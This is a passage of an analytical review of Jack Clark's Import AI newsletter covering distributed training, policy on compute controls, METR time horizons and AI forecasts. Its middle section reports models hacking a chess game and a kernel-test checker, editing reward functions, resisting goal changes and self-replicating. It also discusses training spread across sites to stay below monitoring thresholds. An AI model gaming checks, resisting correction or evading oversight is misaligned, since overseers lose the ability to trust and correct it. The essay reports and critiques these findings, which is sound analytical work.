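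The researchers tested this by training models with between 35 million and 4 billion parameters. They also simulated training models with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, and Streaming DiLoCo was more efficient than the original in these simulations. Because the simulations only estimate how much time chips would spend waiting, they don't establish whether a 100-billion-parameter model trained this way would be as good as one trained in the usual way.

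Six weeks later, Clark discussed another Google study in *Import AI 404* (17 March 2025). The researchers wanted to predict how DiLoCo would perform as models grew. They measured each model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text, and fitted curves of the form

L(N) = A × N^α

where N is the number of parameters, A and α are constants estimated from the experiments, and α is negative because larger models make smaller errors. They fitted separate curves for different numbers of sites, then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters to check the predictions.

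The predictions held up, and DiLoCo did better than ordinary training at those sizes while cutting communication by a factor of more than 100. Adding sites carried a penalty that shrank as the models grew. These results were stronger evidence than the simulations in the earlier paper, though 10 billion parameters was still small compared with DeepSeek's 671 billion.

### Could it get around controls on compute?

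In issue 398, Clark argued that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by monitoring large data centres or large amounts of cloud computing. He imagined models growing across thousands of computers "below the waterline of the monitoring systems". In issue 404 he extended the argument to export controls. He thought monitoring compute and limiting chip exports might both stop working if someone trained a 70-billion-parameter model across about ten data centres, but noted that "no one has shown this yet".

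His argument is strongest against rules based on the size of one facility. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report a computing cluster only if its machines were in a single data centre, so a company could have avoided reporting by spreading the same machines over several sites. But the duty to report a large training run depended on the total number of operations, wherever they took place. A company might still have found it easier to hide a run at several small sites.

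Export controls are harder to avoid through distributed training. It reduces communication between chips, but someone still has to obtain the chips, and spreading them across Chinese cities would not give a Chinese lab more chips.

The diffusion rule did have a weak point, however, because it let each buyer acquire 1,700 H100s without a licence. Ten buyers in Tier 2 countries could have acquired 17,000. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, together they would perform 10^26 operations in a little under six months. This assumes that distributed training works well at a scale nobody had demonstrated. If it did, Clark's argument would support Anthropic's request for a lower limit, rather than show that export controls were useless.

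In December 2024, Clark had also predicted that someone would train a 30-billion-parameter model in a distributed run by April 2025. The largest such model he knew of in March had 15 billion. As he was finishing issue 404, he learned of Boom, a Hugging Face project to train a model with 70 billion to 100 billion parameters on more than 20 trillion tokens. The company expected to need about 5 million H100-hours and hoped to borrow 512 chips for a month from each of about ten data centres. Ten such loans would provide only about 3.7 million hours.

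Prime Intellect began INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter run, in April, as Clark reported in *Import AI 409* (21 April 2025). The run matched his bet on size and timing. But Prime Intellect was using reinforcement learning to improve a model that Alibaba had already trained, so the run did not show that scattered computers could train a model that large from scratch.

Clark was right that distributed training runs would soon involve much larger models. He put "100b distributed training run" in the title of *Import AI 418*, referring to work by China Mobile and the startup Zero Gravity Labs with a 107-billion-parameter model. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B reported that they had trained the 72-billion-parameter model from scratch over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

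For the policies he had in mind, though, total compute matters more than the number of parameters. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, or 0.5% of the threshold in Executive Order 14110 and the diffusion rule. Even Boom, at the size Hugging Face planned, would have reached only about 10% of the threshold. Large companies had meanwhile begun to link their own data centres for training, but each site was still big enough for governments to find.

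## What did it say about misbehaving models and how soon powerful AI would arrive?

Clark worried about losing the means to monitor AI development because he thought the models could become dangerous. He reported several experiments in which models cheated at a task or copied themselves. By late March he was asking whether AI companies and governments needed costlier precautions in case powerful AI arrived by 2027.

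### Models that cheated

In issue 401, Clark covered an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. The researchers told several models to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, cheated only when the researchers prompted them to.

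Clark compared the cheating models to entrepreneurs who exploit grey areas in the law, and he expected AI systems in general to break rules when that helped them win. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the researchers had asked for a win and left the game's files within reach. The models may simply have followed the instruction in a way nobody wanted, which is still a problem for anyone who gives a model a goal without listing every forbidden way to reach it.

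The same issue had a similar case in AI-written GPU code. A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and faster kernels make models cheaper to train and run. The Japanese company Sakana AI had built a system that translated ordinary AI code into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its chips. It then produced many variants of each kernel, kept a record of them, and combined the better ones. Sakana reported that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions.

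Some of the results were bogus. A Twitter user found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test program that let it skip the check for correct answers. Clark labelled this "Fun stuff", but it is directly relevant to reasoning models, because companies also train them by rewarding answers that a program marks as correct. A model that learns to exploit a flaw in the program gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

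Clark treated such behaviour more seriously in issue 404. Three researchers had updated *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, their 2022 paper on how AI systems might come to pursue unintended goals, with recent examples of behaviour they had predicted. Models seemed to know that they were neural networks, and some had edited their own reward function to score more points. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude had planned ahead to stop its developers from changing its goals.

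Clark said that a "whole bunch" of the predictions had come true, but he described the evidence more carefully, with phrases such as "preliminary evidence" and "some constrained experiments". The researchers were also looking for examples that fitted their own predictions. Those examples show that models can behave in these ways, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

Clark then gave his own explanation. A model has to represent the world to solve harder problems, and it comes to see itself as separate from that world. It then begins to act in ways that reward this self while still pursuing the goals its developers set. Finally, it tries to preserve itself and gain autonomy, because training has taught it that the self has value. He concluded that developers should expect a "volition for independence" in any AI trained on a wide range of hard tasks.

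The last two steps need more support than Clark gave them. Developers reward a model for finishing tasks, and he did not explain how that would lead the model to value itself. A model might still resist being switched off because it could not then finish its task, but it could do this without valuing itself. The chess games and Sakana's kernels can also be explained without assuming that the models valued themselves.

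Clark had been more cautious six weeks earlier, in issue 398. He reported that researchers at Fudan University had given two open-weight models software tools and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's Llama model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in nine. Clark pointed out that this showed the models could replicate themselves, but that there was "not yet major evidence" of models wanting to do so. The examples in issue 404 did not provide that evidence.

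### Losing control of AI that behaves well

Issue 398 also covered *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about a danger that could remain even if developers solved the alignment problem. The paper argued that companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers and citizens to function. If AI replaces the workers, the institutions have less reason to serve people.

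They described this happening in three areas:

- In the economy, companies and individuals invest less in human skills once they expect AI to take over the work, even before it can.
- In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and may become an audience themselves, so people have less influence over their own culture.
- In politics, a government that gets its revenue from AI depends less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. It could also use AI to stop protests before they begin.

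People with obedient AI could tell it to protect their interests, but a company that keeps people in jobs to protect them may lose business to one that does not. People as a whole can therefore lose bargaining power even if each owner's AI does exactly what the owner asks. The argument depends on whether voters and governments would change the rules while they still could.

Clark found the paper persuasive and compared even a good outcome to an invasion by friendly, very intelligent aliens. He didn't estimate how likely the loss of control was or how quickly it would happen. The paper's proposed remedies included tracking how AI use relates to economic activity, keeping people involved in important decisions, and strengthening democratic institutions. Clark soon listed economic monitoring among the policies he thought useful regardless of when powerful AI arrived.

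### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The quarter's best evidence on timelines came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In issue 405, Clark covered its new measure of progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

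METR used three sets of tasks:

| Task set | Number of tasks | Human time per task |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST, varied software tasks | 97 | 1 minute to about 8 hours |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 7 | 8 hours |
| SWAA, single steps in software work | 66 | 1 to 60 seconds |

Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with the rules left to be worked out from examples, takes about an hour. METR timed people on such tasks, ran each model on them, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

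P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a 50% horizon of about an hour. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it could complete four times out of five, was 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 1, so on the same curve Claude would have roughly an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

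METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. Clark reported its estimate that AI would probably be able to do a month of human work, or 167 hours, by 2030. Going from 1 hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings, or roughly 52 months at that rate, which gives a date of July 2029. The same calculation for the 80% horizon, starting from 15 minutes, gives September 2030.

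METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone. Clark therefore went beyond the measure when he described it as the time "you can trust them to do something reasonably well by themselves". Models usually finish much faster than people. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the work might need much less than an hour for a "one-hour" task.

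### METR's later figures

Progress was faster than the seven-month trend. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) listed each year's best horizons, and METR published an update in November 2026. Recent models in the update, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Year | Model | 50% horizon |
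|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

Twenty months passed between issue 405 and the update. Under the old trend, the horizon would have risen from one hour to about seven. If a working week is 40 hours, the actual increase was more than five times as large. Faisal gives the recent doubling time as 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, two years earlier than under the trend Clark reported.

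Even Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected slower progress. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March this already looked much too low, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Her evidence was imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

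The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

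A tenfold rise in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On this view, the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 overstates what models gained in 2024, and the rise from o1 to GPT-5.2 was more impressive.

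A harder problem is that METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that measurement was becoming more difficult. They included tasks that call for judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. When asked to design new tests for AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

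Ordinary work inside AI companies may also be harder for models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because he used estimates, the ratios don't show how far off METR's own measurements are. But they are a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week.

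### What to do if powerful AI comes soon

Clark opened issue 405 with an essay on when powerful AI would arrive, though he did not define "powerful". He wrote that he wanted to be more forthright, as an individual, about his belief that it was coming soon, probably during the Trump administration. He increasingly feared that people with even shorter timelines were right and that it might come in late 2026 or 2027.

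Until then, he had supported four kinds of policy that he thought worth having whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040:

- building up independent organisations to measure and test AI;
- getting governments to monitor its effects on the economy;
- investing in chip manufacturing and electricity;
- improving security at the leading AI companies.

He called these "no regret" actions, but thought they would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI came by 2027. He then considered three stronger measures that might be "regretful" if powerful AI came late.

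One was extreme security at AI companies, to protect them from hackers and disloyal staff. Clark expected this to make employees miserable and slow down research. Companies might eventually find it too burdensome and abandon it.

Another was to legally require companies to have outside organisations test their models before release, which companies were then doing voluntarily. He thought this would be very costly and slow down development, and might turn people against regulation. He saw the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as a preview.

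He also considered publicising specific ways to misuse AI, perhaps with demonstrations, to get policymakers' attention. But the public might ignore later warnings if the harm never came, and warnings that were too specific might give someone the idea.

Clark explained the costs of acting too soon in some detail, but said little about the costs of acting too late. Suppose p is the chance that powerful AI comes soon, L is the harm a measure would then prevent, and C is what it would cost if AI came late. The measure is worth taking if

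p × L > (1 − p) × C

The essay is mostly about C. Readers who agreed with Clark about every cost could still favour mandatory testing if they thought L was enormous, and his writing about the stakes suggests it might be. He ended by asking for a wider discussion and endorsed none of the three measures.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, objected strongly in an online discussion that day. He wrote that Amodei was warning of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe while Clark worried that security and testing would be annoying. Samin took this as Anthropic arguing against regulation because it might slow progress. He thought the company should instead make policymakers understand the dangers many of its employees believed in.

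Another participant replied that Samin had left out important context. Samin had quoted the passage about the costs of security and testing but not the one before it, in which Clark called his existing policies insufficient. The participant said that, in context, Clark seemed to be arguing that he should take the stronger measures more seriously.

The reply describes the essay better. Clark was also writing for himself, so the essay is weak evidence of Anthropic's position. But Samin had a point about the balance of the argument. Clark was head of policy at a company that would have to pay for mandatory testing, and he described the cost of testing much more vividly than its benefit.

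### Clark's forecast for automated AI research

By May 2026, Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (issue 455). He meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He did not expect it in 2026, and put the chance by 2027 at 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

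His deadline had barely moved. In the 2025 essay it was "this Presidential Administration", which ends in January 2029, and in the later one it was "the end of 2028", though the later forecast is much easier to check.

Clark based it mainly on published test results. Anthropic had asked successive models to speed up a program for training a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On another test, in which AI agents fine-tune small models, the best agents scored 25–28% and human teams scored 51%. Clark concluded that AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of the engineering, but that it was unclear how much of the research it could do.

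He also explained why automated research would make misalignment more dangerous. If a method for aligning models were 99.9% accurate and each generation built the next, accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations (0.999^50) and about 61% after 500. This assumes that errors accumulate uncorrected, but correcting them would be difficult if the models were already smarter than the people supervising them.

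Evidence from later in 2026 fits his distinction between engineering and research. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

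As the forecasts became more concrete, Clark and Amodei both came to favour stronger action. In *Import AI 458*, Clark wrote that slowing AI down would probably be good if countries could coordinate it, but that they were not doing so. In November 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing at the leading AI companies, though he opposed a general pause. Clark had listed one of the measures Amodei wanted as potentially regrettable twenty months earlier.

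### Three forecasts with dates

Clark also made smaller predictions with deadlines. After describing Sakana's system in issue 401, he expected at least one widely used CUDA kernel to come from AI-driven optimisation by the end of 2025. He was right about the direction: in issue 455, he cited Meta's use of language models to generate optimised kernels for its own infrastructure. But those kernels were in Triton, another language for programming GPUs, and use inside one company falls a little short of his prediction. By then, he had also noted that kernels suit AI unusually well because a program can check the results, though Sakana's experience shows that the checking program has to be sound.

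Issue 402 covered BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks that DeepMind designed because models were scoring over 90% on the previous version. OpenAI's o3-mini led with 54.2%, and the best model without special training in reasoning scored 23.9%. Clark guessed that the top score would reach 80% by the end of 2025 and at least 90% by the middle of 2026. He wrote that lower scores would suggest that some part of reasoning was harder to improve than people expected.

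He left this test out of his survey of benchmarks in issue 455, so the survey did not settle the bet. To reach 80% on time, scores had to rise by about 2.6 points a month. Scores on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, rose by almost 5 points a month between September 2024 and December 2025. His guess was therefore plausible, but the CORE-Bench results do not show whether scores on the test he bet on reached 80%.

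Clark, who had a toddler, wanted a robot to clean up and put away the groceries. After seeing Figure's robots in February 2025, he thought he would be able to buy one by the end of 2026. Three months earlier, he had thought such robots unlikely before 2027.

By March 2026 Figure's newer Helix 02 robot could tidy a living room, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. That is progress on the chores Clark had in mind, but a demonstration does not show that a family can buy the robot and rely on it. In issue 458, Clark predicted that two-legged robots would begin useful work alongside human tradespeople in April 2028. That work differs from tidying a house, but the prediction suggests that he no longer expected capable humanoids to spread quickly. If he cannot buy his robot by 31 December 2026, the more cautious forecast he gave up will have been more accurate.
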